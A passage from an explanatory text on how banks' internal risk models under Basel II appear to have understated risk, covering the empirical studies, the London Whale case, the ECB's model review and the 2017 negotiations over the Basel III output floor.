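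If the lending staff had believed the lower PDs, they would have had reason to charge less, because each loan needed less capital and they would have expected to lose less on it. On a €10 million loan with an LGD of 45%, cutting the PD from 2% to 1% reduces the expected annual loss from €90,000 to €45,000, a difference of 0.45% of the loan. Competition from other lenders should then have pushed the interest rate down. The rate was higher instead, so whoever set it probably saw a risk that the reported PD did not include.

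Martin Hellwig warned in 1996 that a bank might keep a separate model for the regulator, and Basel II's use test was supposed to prevent this. But a loan's price depends on much more than the borrower's probability of default (PD), so a bank can use the official PD in its pricing system, add a margin for what its loan officers know about the customer, and still pass the test.

The interest-rate evidence has weaknesses. The firms did not have to report the interest they paid, so Behn and colleagues estimated the rates by matching loan records with the banks' income statements. A loan with poor collateral should also carry a higher rate even if the PD is right. And a bank may have had more bargaining power over customers in the portfolios it moved first, which would let it charge them more without any extra risk. Behn and colleagues reply that bargaining power does not explain why the underestimation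 was largest where a lower PD saved the most capital. None of these explanations accounts for the extra defaults.

The interest rates are good evidence that someone in the bank knew the loans were riskier than reported, but they are not evidence that anyone falsified a number. The same pattern would appear if a modelling team looked for the lowest estimate its supervisor would accept while loan officers in another department kept pricing loans from experience.

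Banks that adopted the internal ratings-based approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the standardised approach, and the increase went to firms with low PDs. As Basel II's designers had hoped, banks steered credit towards borrowers that their models rated as safe, but the models were poor at identifying safe borrowers. Only very large banks could afford the systems required for internal ratings, so the capital savings went to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

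### Which banks reported less risk

If banks understate their risks to save capital, those with the least capital to spare should do it most. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this with syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. American regulators require large banks to report their PD for each such loan every quarter, so the two economists could compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Their data covered fifteen banks, 7,569 borrowers and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they took the median of the reported PDs and measured how far each bank's PD was from it.

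Some banks consistently estimated lower probabilities of default (PDs) than others. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio was one percentage point lower, its PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference in PDs between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, which could change risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

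Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- Reporting low PDs might have affected the capital ratio, rather than the other way round. But low PDs raise the ratio, so this would produce the opposite pattern.
- Banks with little capital might just be bad at modelling. But a bad modeller should make mistakes in both directions.
- A bank that likes risk might hold little capital and also be optimistic about its borrowers. But the same bank reported lower PDs at times when it had less capital, and its attitude to risk is unlikely to change that quickly.
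- A choosy bank might join only the loans that it considers safer than other banks do. But the pattern was at least as strong for new loans at the banks that had arranged them, which have less choice about taking part.

Interest rates supported the same conclusion as in Germany. The PDs from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set rates using some information they left out of their PDs. The link between low capital and low PDs was also stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, about which there is less outside information to contradict a bank's estimate. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same conclusions.

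However, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PDs with its peers' and not with defaults, so they could not show that the lower PDs were too low. Some of the banks were also still in the trial period before approval, when their PDs did not yet affect their capital requirements. American banks had even less to gain from low PDs after 2011, because the Collins Amendment prevented their models from lowering those requirements. Consistent with this, one of the study's two measures of capital pressure was statistically significant only for the foreign banks, although the estimate for American banks was about the usual size.

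Behn and colleagues found the largest underestimation for safe borrowers in the German data, while Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect of low capital for risky ones. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the IRB formula. Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, and Plosser and Santos that a bank needs a larger cut on a risky loan to save the same amount. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the theory fits either result, neither result tests it much.

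Banks' estimates also differ for reasons other than deliberate understatement. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, later used the same kind of confidential data and traced the disagreement about PDs partly to differences in credit models, as well as to incentives and private information. Two honest banks with different models will give the same borrower different PDs, so a lower PD does not by itself show that a bank deliberately understated its risk.

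### Whole balance sheets

Researchers studying the same question in other countries could not see individual loans. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, used the annual accounts of 115 banks from 21 rich countries for 2004 to 2010 to measure each bank's average risk weight. All of these banks won approval for the IRB approach between 2007 and 2010, so the study could use the differences in timing.

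After approval, the average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the bank in the first example, with $1,000 million of assets and $50 million of capital, that would cut risk-weighted assets from $520 million to $491 million and raise the capital ratio from 9.6% to 10.2%. The capital ratio of the average bank in the sample rose by 0.64 percentage points. These changes were modest compared with the 44% cut that Northern Rock reported, partly because the transitional floors were still in force and banks moved their portfolios in stages.

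The fall was larger at banks with little capital, again as would be expected if banks were shading their estimates. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no sign that these banks had worse models, and found that they raised their dividends more after approval. Among banks that failed during the crisis, the average risk weight rose before the failure at those without IRB approval, as it should when loans are going bad. It did not rise at banks with approval, and it fell at approved banks that had little capital.

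Annual accounts can't show whether a bank lowered its estimate of an existing borrower's probability of default or replaced that borrower with a safer one. Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the mix of loan types, but a bank can also move to safer borrowers within a type. Weak banks had good reason to do so after 2007, when investors and supervisors were pressing them to cut risk. The study is therefore better evidence that risk weights fell most at weak banks than that those banks deliberately understated their risks. Mariathasan and Merrouche themselves conclude that strategic modelling explains part of the decline.

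### Trading-book models

VaR is easier to check than a PD, because a trading desk produces a new result every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted the exceptions (days on which the loss was larger than the VaR) at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Their sample had 497 observations, each covering one bank for one quarter. In a quarter with 63 trading days, an accurate 99% model should produce 0.63 exceptions on average.

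| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The average for the whole period is close to what it should be because the errors in the calm years and the crisis offset each other. In the calm years the banks had far fewer exceptions than expected, so if anything they overstated their risk. In the crisis they averaged 1.52 a quarter, more than twice the expected number. At that rate, about six a year, the average bank would have been in the yellow zone of the Basel Committee's backtest.

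Poor models could produce this pattern even if banks weren't deliberately understating their risks. A VaR based on last year's prices is too low when markets become volatile and too high after they calm down. But this problem should affect most banks at about the same time, and Begley and colleagues also found differences between banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower than usual, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average for the whole period. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading books, after a fall in the bank's share price, and when the financial system was under stress.

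A bank might understate its VaR despite the backtest because doing so reduces the capital it needs today, while the penalty comes later, if at all. This can be worthwhile for a bank that would find it very expensive to raise capital now. It may rebuild its capital from profits before anyone notices, or prices may not move enough to cause exceptions.

A bank's failure to foresee the crisis might explain both its loss of equity and the breakdown of its model. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions over the past year wants to avoid a fifth, which would raise its multiplier and bring in its supervisor. After the fifth, much of that penalty is already in place, so the bank has less to lose from another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next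 quarter as banks just below it. Models are unlikely to become so much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth. Still, a model that has started to fail in a turbulent market tends to keep failing, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A bank's VaR normally rises when markets have recently been volatile. Begley and colleagues also found that this link was weaker at banks with little equity, which suggests that these banks used their discretion over the volatility estimates in their models, which could have lowered their figures. They could have done this without breaking any rule, since the 1996 amendment left such choices to the bank.

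### The London Whale

Statistical studies can show a tendency to understate risk, but not whether it was deliberate. The best-documented case of a bank changing a model partly to lower its capital requirement is that of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Bruno Iksil traded them from London, in positions so large that other traders called him the "London Whale". The bank first announced a loss in May, putting it at $2 billion. Even at that size, the loss led the trade magazine GlobalCapital to suggest, in *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, that the affair might end the use of traditional measures of risk.

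In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its limit too. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model for the office, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million without any cut in its positions. The traders then kept adding to those positions. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the loss and published its findings in March 2013. The bank's internal emails and documents showed that the office was under pressure to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and that its staff saw the new model as a way to lower both the VaR and the capital requirement.

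According to JPMorgan's own inquiry, the office also ran the new model on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to another by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. The bank returned to the old model in May, which raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

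At UBS in 2007, the Swiss supervisor found a harmful mistake but no sign of intent. At JPMorgan, the Chief Investment Office wanted a lower risk figure, and a faulty spreadsheet produced one. People who are pleased with a result have little reason to check it, so an innocent mistake is much more likely to go uncorrected if it lowers the capital requirement than if it raises it. Over many models, this would produce the downward bias that the statistical studies found, even if every mistake was honest.

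The old model would not have predicted the loss either, because VaR estimates how much could be lost on a bad day, and the office lost its $6.2 billion over several months. But under the old model, the office would have stayed at or above its limit, and managers would have had to cut the positions or openly accept more risk. JPMorgan could absorb the loss easily and made a profit that year, so the case is evidence about how banks treat their models, not about whether they have enough capital.

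### What supervisors could correct

Supervisors had to approve every model, so the results also depended on how strict they were. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that average risk weights fell more in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers and where each supervisor oversaw many IRB banks.

*Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models* (Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues, 2021) found a similar divide over a longer period. It followed 52 listed banks in 14 European countries, whose average risk weight fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019. In countries with lax rules, risk weights fell when a bank switched to the IRB approach and kept falling afterwards. In countries with strict supervision, they stayed roughly level after the switch and rose when the rules became tighter.

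The banks also became more alike, although the Basel Committee had expected internal models to bring out the differences between them. In countries with high risk, measured by what investors paid to insure against a government default, the average risk weight started high but then fell faster than in countries with medium risk. Böhnke and colleagues conclude that the average risk weight came to understate the risk at these banks. They suggest that supervisors were strict mainly where banks could withstand a higher capital requirement, because raising the requirement at a weak bank may force it to cut lending or push it closer to failure.

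In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks and of their internal models, including those that national supervisors had approved. It began a targeted review of the models in 2016 and carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings that banks had to address and an increase of about €275 billion in risk-weighted assets over three years, which corresponds to €22 billion of capital at the 8% minimum. According to the Risk.net article *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*, the review lowered the banks' common equity ratio by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

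For the models under investigation, the increase was 12%, which the ECB attributed to banks having more risk than they had estimated. This is the most direct official evidence that the estimates were too low, since correcting random mistakes would have lowered the requirement about as often as it raised it. But the 12% includes mistakes, new safety margins and changes of interpretation as well as shading. A supervisor mainly looks for underestimates, and when it finds a gap in the data it usually demands a safety margin, which can only raise the requirement. The review also aimed to make banks apply the rules consistently, and a bank that had followed its old national supervisor's reading of a rule had not shaded its estimates.

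The review shows that a determined supervisor can find and correct many problems in banks' models. But it took about five years, and it came almost a decade after most of the banks had started using their models.

### Safer mortgages in Britain

The studies above concern the accuracy of banks' estimates. Basel II also aimed to stop rewarding banks for choosing the riskier of two loans with the same risk weight, and the evidence on this point is more favourable. In a 2018 study for the Bank of England, Hinterschweiger and colleagues concluded that Basel II may have reduced British banks' incentive to make riskier mortgages. They believed theirs was one of the first studies to find such an effect.

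The IRB formula shows why the effect could be large. Basel I required £4,000 of capital for a £100,000 mortgage whether the borrower had put down half the price of the house or almost nothing. Under the IRB approach, these two mortgages might look like this, before the scaling factor of 1.06:

| | Large deposit | Small deposit |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.5% | 2% |
| LGD | 10% | 25% |
| Risk weight | 8% | 49% |
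| Capital for £100,000 | £620 | £3,910 |

The riskier mortgage now requires more than six times as much capital as the safer one, so it has to earn much more to be worth making. A bank that responds by lending to people with larger deposits has reduced its risk, and its lower capital requirement is partly justified.

The conclusion is rightly cautious, because British banks adopted the new approach just as house prices were falling and funding was becoming scarce, both of which gave lenders other reasons to avoid borrowers with small deposits. Hinterschweiger and colleagues also do not claim that the estimates were accurate. They argue that Basel II's designers wrongly assumed that a rule that makes fine distinctions in advance would turn out to make the right ones.

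The British and German findings are therefore compatible. Banks in both countries moved towards loans that the formula favoured, and in Germany the favoured companies defaulted more often than their PDs implied. Banks may find it harder to understate the risk of mortgages, since each bank has hundreds of thousands of them and the size of the deposit is easy to check, whereas the PD of a medium-sized company depends heavily on the bank's own judgement. Plosser and Santos's result for companies without publicly traded shares is consistent with this explanation.

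### Intended, real or shaded

No study divides the fall in risk weights into its parts, but a rough calculation gives some idea of their size. In Böhnke and colleagues' sample, the average risk weight fell by 14.3 percentage points between 2007 and 2019, or 29%. Raising the 2019 average by 12%, in line with the ECB's corrections, would take it from 35.5% to 39.7% and undo about 30% of the fall.

This estimate could be too high, because the corrections also covered problems other than shading and applied only to the models the ECB investigated. It could also be too low, because the ECB could correct only what it found, and some of its corrections were already in the 2019 figures. The ECB also had no authority in several of the 14 countries.

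The Basel Committee certainly intended part of the fall. In its 2006 impact study, large banks' requirements were lower under the foundation approach than under the standardised one, and lowest under the advanced approach. Banks supplied the estimates for that study too, although no bank's requirement depended on them at the time. The largest planned reductions were for mortgages, which make up much of European banks' lending.

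Some of the fall in average risk weights also reflected a real shift towards lower-risk assets. After the crisis banks held more cash and government bonds, partly to meet the new liquidity rules, and these assets have a risk weight of zero or close to it. A bank that adds them lowers its average risk weight without changing its models. The results depend on which banks are studied as well. At Europe's very largest banks, the average had already fallen a long way under Basel I, according to the Institute of International Finance's figures.

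Understatement therefore probably explains less than half of the average fall. The studies agree that the lowest estimates tended to come from the banks with the least capital, which is a greater concern than the average. Suppose a bank reports a Tier 1 ratio of 8.5%, just enough for the Basel III minimum and buffer. If its risk-weighted assets should be a third higher, as Plosser and Santos's widest gap implies, its true ratio is 6.4%. It has used up most of its buffer, but the limits on dividends and bonuses do not apply because it still reports 8.5%.

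## Why the Basel Committee set an output floor in 2017

The studies of real loans needed confidential records and took years to complete. The Basel Committee compared banks' models more quickly by giving a group of banks the same hypothetical portfolio and asking each how much capital the portfolio would need. Because the positions were identical, any differences had to come from the banks' models or from their supervisors' rules. The answers differed so much that the Committee decided to limit the models.

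### The same portfolio at different banks

In the first exercise, 15 banks ran their models on simple trading positions. According to the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), about a quarter of the variation on the diversified portfolio came from the multipliers that supervisors applied to individual banks. Supervisors usually did not publish these multipliers, so investors comparing two banks' capital ratios could not adjust for them.

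A second exercise, in June 2013, covered 17 banks from nine countries and added more complex trades. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives these capital requirements, with every bank's multiplier set to three to remove the supervisors' influence:

| | Less complex positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest requirement | €8.0m | €6.3m |
| Median requirement | €12.0m | €14.2m |
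| Highest requirement | €18.5m | €19.7m |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The first exercise had also produced a ratio of 2.3 for its main portfolio.

Some of the variation had simple causes. For example, banks used price histories of different lengths and converted one-day losses into ten-day losses in different ways. But when the Committee recalculated VaR with the same assumptions on these points, the variation fell by only about a third. The rest arose because banks had calculated different past profits and losses for the same positions.

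Banks also disagreed about diversification, the reduction in risk that comes from holding positions that don't all lose money at once. For the portfolio containing all the positions, their estimates of this reduction ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks add up to €100 million, the most cautious bank would put the combined risk at €40 million and the least cautious at €13 million.

The Committee did not try to judge which bank was right. It thought some variety was useful, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks used the same model. The portfolios were also artificial, so the results show how much requirements could differ but don't measure the actual differences between banks' requirements.

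Basel 2.5 had let banks use their own models to calculate capital charges for certain tranches of company debt, subject to a floor of 8% of the standardised charge. In the exercise, that standardised charge varied more between banks than any of the modelled charges did, because the banks calculated it from their own estimates of default probability and loss given default. The Committee concluded that a floor may not reduce variation if it depends on modelled inputs itself, which mattered for the design of the later floor.

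For loans, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For some outliers, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10% to 8% or 12%. Most banks were closer together than that, and across more than 100 banks, most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what they held.

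### Why honest models disagree

Banks had a motive to choose low estimates, and the studies of German and American loans suggest that some did. But estimates would differ even without that motive. Hinterschweiger and colleagues at the Bank of England imagined 100 banks that all use the same model, which is right on average. Every bank lends to borrowers with a true PD of 0.1%, but each has its own random sample of past loans.

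Suppose each sample contains 10,000 observations, such as 2,000 companies followed for five years. A bank should see ten defaults, but by chance it may see four or seventeen. About 95 of the 100 banks will estimate a PD between 0.04% and 0.17%. Under the IRB formula, for a company loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the two ends of that range give very different requirements:

| | Low estimate | True value | High estimate |
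|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Risk weight | 17% | 30% | 40% |
| Capital for a €100m loan | €1.4m | €2.4m | €3.2m |

With 100,000 observations, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%. Real banks' estimates are less certain than those of these imaginary banks, because defaults cluster in recessions and five years of data may not include one. The Committee's own comparisons are consistent with this explanation, since banks' risk weights differed most for governments and other banks, which rarely default.

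Whether a more realistic model is more accurate also depends on the amount of data. Hinterschweiger and colleagues simulated a share whose risk on any day depends on the previous three days. They then fitted five models, each using a different number of previous days, from one to five. With ten years of data, the one-day model had the smallest average error, even though the three-day model was the correct one. With 40 years of data, the three-day model had the smallest error.

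This is again the trade-off between bias and variance. The one-day model is biased because it leaves out two days that matter, but it has fewer quantities to estimate. With little data, the three-day model fits chance patterns in the sample, so its results vary more.

Variation in banks' risk estimates is a problem for the banking system even when the average is right, because one bank's surplus capital does not cover another's losses. Sampling error can't explain all of the variation, since it gives no reason for the lowest estimates to come from the banks with the least capital, as Plosser and Santos found.

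The two explanations imply different remedies. More inspections and penalties might deter a bank from understating its risk, but they can't make up for a lack of data on defaults. Where data are scarce, the regulator has to set the estimate itself or limit the effect of the bank's estimate.

### Limits on what banks could model

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed to stop banks from using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for some loans, including those to financial institutions, because it thought banks could not estimate the inputs reliably enough. For other loans, it proposed minimum values for the probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD). The Committee also promised not to raise overall capital requirements significantly.

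The plan would also have ended the IRB approach for companies with more than €50 billion of assets, as the Risk.net article *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models* reports. Trade associations replied that the standardised weights would make lending to weaker companies more profitable and so increase banks' risk. The final version was milder. For large companies and other banks, a bank could still estimate the PD but no longer the LGD. The table, which draws on the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), shows where banks' own estimates survived:

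| Exposure | Before | After the 2017 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | Foundation or advanced IRB | Foundation IRB only |
| Companies in groups with revenue above €500m | Foundation or advanced IRB | Foundation IRB only |
| Smaller companies | Foundation or advanced IRB | No change |
| Mortgages and other retail loans | Own PD, LGD and EAD | No change |
| Shares | IRB allowed | Standardised approach only |
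| Operational risk | Own model allowed | One formula for all banks |

This roughly matches how much default data is available. Retail loans are numerous and produce many defaults, while large companies and banks produce few. Letting a bank keep using its own estimate of the probability of default (PD) for large companies fits less well, since PD is hard to estimate for these borrowers.

*The Tower of Basel III*, a comparison of the rules in different countries by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, lists the minimum values. The minimum PD for companies rose from 0.03% to 0.05%, which raises the lowest possible risk weight for the company loan in the earlier example from 14% to 20%. A bank that estimates its own LGD for an unsecured company loan has to use at least 25%. The Committee also dropped the scaling factor of 1.06, which it thought unnecessary with these limits in place.

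For mortgages, the minimums are 0.05% for PD and 5% for LGD. A £100,000 mortgage reported at both minimums would have a risk weight of about 0.7% and require roughly £55 of capital. The minimums rule out absurd estimates but leave mortgage lenders wide discretion.

The Committee abolished banks' own models for operational risk. Fines for misconduct had been among the largest losses since the crisis, and the Committee considered such losses hard to model. The new formula multiplies a charge based on the bank's income by a factor that reflects its losses over the past ten years. A bank's past losses therefore still affect its capital requirement, but the bank no longer chooses how to use them to forecast future losses.

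The trading-book rules also changed, with expected shortfall replacing VaR. VaR is a loss threshold, and expected shortfall is the average loss on days when losses exceed it. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $1 million, but on days when they lose more than that, one loses $1.2 million on average and the other $8 million. Only expected shortfall reflects this difference. UBS's super senior tranches were like the second desk. Expected shortfall would have revealed this risk only if the price data included a comparable collapse, so the rules require data from a period of market stress.

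Supervisors were also to approve models desk by desk. Each desk has to pass its own backtest and show that the profits and losses in its model match its actual ones. A desk that fails has to use the standardised approach. A bank-wide backtest had allowed accurate models on some desks to hide a bad one on another. Banks were to apply these rules from 2019, but in December 2017 the Committee postponed them to 2022.

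### How the output floor works

All these limits apply to particular inputs or types of business. The output floor applies to the total:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the total using the bank's approved models) and (72.5% of the total using only standardised approaches)

The effect depends on how far the bank's models have lowered its total. Here are two banks, each with standardised risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8:

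| | Models give 80 | Models give 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets that count | 80 | 72.5 |
| Increase caused by the floor | None | 32% |
| Capital ratio before the floor | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Capital ratio after the floor | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The output floor doesn't affect a bank whose models put its risk-weighted assets at 80% of the standardised total, even if the correct figure is 95%. That bank could lower its estimates by about another 9% before reaching the floor of 72.5%. A bank whose models give 55% has to use 72.5%, even if its loans are as safe as it reports. The floor applies whether or not a bank has understated its risk, and it limits the reduction a bank can get from using its own models to 27.5% of the standardised total.

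The mix of a bank's business also matters. Imagine a specialised mortgage lender whose models give 40 against a standardised total of 100. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets by 81%. A more varied bank has the same mortgage models but also lends to companies:

| | Standardised | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 16 |
| Company loans | 60 | 57 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

This bank is just above the floor, so its mortgage estimates count in full. A separate floor for each type of loan would have treated the two lenders' mortgages alike. The Asian Banker's *Global deal on Basel bank capital rules* reports that the Committee rejected separate floors for products such as mortgages and backed a single floor for all assets as the simplest form. A single floor gives the most room for low estimates to banks that also have business on which their models save little capital.

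The Committee planned to introduce the floor at 50% in 2022 and raise it each year until it reached 72.5% in 2027. A bank at 55 would notice nothing until 2024, when the floor reached 60%. Until 2027, supervisors could also limit the total increase to 25% of the bank's risk-weighted assets before the floor. For this bank, the limit would mean 68.75 instead of 70 in 2026. (When the pandemic began in 2020, the Committee moved the whole timetable back by a year.)

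### The dispute over the level

In November 2016, Stefan Ingves, the governor of Sweden's central bank and chairman of the Basel Committee, announced most of the agreement in Santiago, Chile. In *Reflections of a Basel Committee Chairman* (Ingves, 2016), he said he expected the package to include an output floor but left its level open. The remaining negotiations took another year.

The United States wanted a high floor. This would change little for large American banks, because the Collins Amendment already prevented them from using models to lower their requirements. It would affect European banks much more. The European Union had kept the Basel I floor of 80% on paper, but Andrea Enria, who then led the European Banking Authority, found that national supervisors enforced it unevenly. Later, as head of banking supervision at the ECB, he said that in a number of countries it had not constrained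 any bank. His speech *Basel III implementation* (2021) is one of the fullest defences of the new floor.

At the end of 2016 Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank still said that preventing an output floor was a priority for Germany, according to Treasury & Risk's *Global Bank Regulators Stick to Their Guns* (2016). By March 2017 he was ready to compromise. Gulf Times' *G-20 spa trip offers bank rule opening if US comes to deal* quotes his estimate that most German banks would need less than 5% more capital and that a few would need about 20% more.

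Ingves then proposed a floor that would start at 45% in 2021 and reach 75% in 2027. France refused. François Villeroy de Galhau, the governor of the Banque de France, said that a 75% floor would make the standardised approach the constraint for half of the international banks. The Banque de France expected a 70% floor to constrain only a quarter, according to GlobalCapital's *When does Basel III become Basel IV?*. If a bank's own models put its risk-weighted assets at 55% of the standardised figure, a 70% floor would raise them by 27% and a 75% floor by 36%.

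In June Germany moved back towards the French position. Bloomberg's *Global Bank-Capital Talks Falter as Germany Hardens Dissent* (2017) cites unnamed people close to the talks, who said Germany wanted to support France's new president, Emmanuel Macron. They said it also doubted that the United States would keep its side of a deal, because the US Treasury had just recommended delaying two standards that the Committee had already completed.

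The United States softened its position in the autumn, and on 7 December 2017 the Committee's oversight body agreed on 72.5%, halfway between 70% and 75%. In *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Stefan Ingves* (2026), Ingves said that Basel II had in effect let banks "grade their own exams", and that the floor was needed to connect their models to the standardised approach. He admitted that there was "nothing academically beautiful" about 72.5%, which was the number most members could accept.

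Felix Hufeld, president of the German supervisor BaFin, says in BaFin's *Basel III Reform Package* (2018) that he was "not overjoyed". He had refused to accept any deal that ended the use of models, and he regarded their continued use as the main result.

The evidence supported some limit on models, but no study had shown that the largest saving allowed should be 27.5% rather than 30%. Mario Draghi, who chaired the oversight body, said the aim was to reduce unwanted variation in risk weights, not to raise capital, according to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* (2017). The floor reduces that variation only at the low end of the range, since it does not lower estimates that are too high.

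### Objections and replies

Banks objected most to the treatment of safe loans. Finance Finland's *The European finalisation of Basel III* (2018), which the Danish and Swedish banking associations also signed, argues that a bank at the floor has a reason to lend to riskier customers. Suppose such a bank can lend €100 million to either of two unrated companies. Both have a standardised weight of 100%, but the bank's models assign 30% to one and 90% to the other. Under the models alone, the loans need €2.4 million and €7.2 million of capital. While the floor binds, each loan adds €5.8 million to the bank's capital requirement. The floor therefore raises the requirement for the safer loan and lowers it for the riskier one, which is the old problem with Basel I.

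This is correct for a bank that the floor binds. The floor can push a safe bank towards more risk, but only until the bank's modelled requirement exceeds the floor, because its models then determine its requirement again.

The Nordic associations also thought the standardised weights for mortgages were too high for their countries. They cited loss records from European banks, which suggested that a cautious weight could be below 20% for loans of up to 80% of a home's value. The new standardised weights for most such loans run from 20% to 30%, and 72.5% of that is 14.5% to 22%. On average, the floor is therefore not far from the associations' own figure, and it is a problem mainly for banks whose models produce much lower weights. The associations' figures for mortgage defaults start in 2000 and so leave out the Nordic banking crisis of the early 1990s, although most losses in that crisis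 came from companies and commercial property.

They had a better case that the weights were crude. The standardised weight for a mortgage depends on the loan's size relative to the home's value, and the bank normally has to use the value when it made the loan. Suppose two identical houses are each now worth €300,000 and each have a mortgage of €90,000. If one owner borrowed this year, the loan is 30% of the value and has a weight of 20%. If the neighbour borrowed the same amount decades ago, when the house was worth €100,000, the loan is 90% of the value and has a weight of 40%. The risk is the same, and a bank's own model could easily reflect that.

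Most European companies have no credit rating, so their standardised weight is 100%, or 85% for smaller ones. The associations proposed that banks use their own approved ratings to identify sound companies and give them a weight of 65%. This would distinguish better between borrowers, but it would also put the banks' estimates back into the calculation meant to check them. The trading exercise of 2013 had already shown that a floor of this kind may not reduce variation.

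Hufeld raised a different concern, arguing that modelling forces banks to understand their risks in detail and that supervisors need this knowledge too. A bank bound by the floor cannot reduce its capital requirement with a better model, so it may stop paying for one. However, to set interest rates and avoid losses, it still needs to know which borrowers are likely to default. Basel II required banks to use their models to run their business, and a bank that would give up good risk measurement once it no longer reduced its capital requirement was not really doing so.

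The European Banking Federation's *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016), a letter to Ingves, argued that Europe already had enough protection because the ECB was reviewing banks' models and the leverage ratio limited the damage if they were wrong. Enria, who ran the ECB's supervision when it finished the review, regarded the review and an output floor as complements. The review had shown that the models needed correcting and that supervisors could correct them. The leverage ratio is a weaker substitute for a floor because it ignores risk.

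The European federation also complained that the floor would hit Europe harder than the United States. European banks keep their mortgages on their balance sheets, while American banks sell many of theirs. They also had to meet extra Pillar 2 requirements of about 4% of risk-weighted assets, which would grow if the floor raised those assets. The Nordic associations suggested applying the floor only to the Basel minimum and buffers, as a separate test. In their example, a bank needs capital of 12% of its modelled risk-weighted assets or 8% of the floored ones, whichever is more:

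| For a bank whose models give 55 | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| No floor: 12% of 55 | 6.6 |
| Floor as a separate test: 8% of 72.5 | 5.8, so the bank still needs 6.6 |
| Floor applied to all requirements: 12% of 72.5 | 8.7 |

If the floor were applied as a separate test, it would have no effect even on this bank. Enria rejected a separate test because it went against the Basel agreement and gave each bank two versions of its risk-weighted assets. He offered a narrower remedy: the ECB would not let Pillar 2 requirements rise in euros just because the floor had raised risk-weighted assets. This addresses the fair part of the complaint, that a bank should not have to hold extra capital twice for the same doubt about its models.

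### How many banks the floor would bind

The Committee has published regular estimates of the floor's effect. An early one, reported in the Risk.net article *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*, varied widely by region. The floor would be the binding constraint for 41% of the European banks in the sample, 6% of those in the Americas and 34% of those elsewhere.

Later estimates were lower. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports that the floor would bind almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021, and *Basel III output floor set to bind 25% of large banks* gives nearly the same figure for large international banks. The Banque de France had expected about the same share from a floor of 70%. The samples changed between reports, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

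Corrections to the models may explain part of the difference. If a bank at 65 has to raise its risk-weighted assets by 12%, the average increase in the ECB's review, it ends up at 73, just above the floor. For such a bank, stricter supervision and the floor lead to almost the same requirement.

The increase in total capital is small. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* reports that the Basel Committee, using data for the end of 2024, estimated that the final reforms together would raise the minimum for 84 large banks by 2.1% on average. Some of those banks would face large increases, while others would see no increase or even a reduction. In March 2026 the Committee reported that the average effect on large banks' Tier 1 requirements had fallen, mainly because more countries had put the rules into force.

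## How countries adopted, delayed or dropped the output floor, 2018–2026

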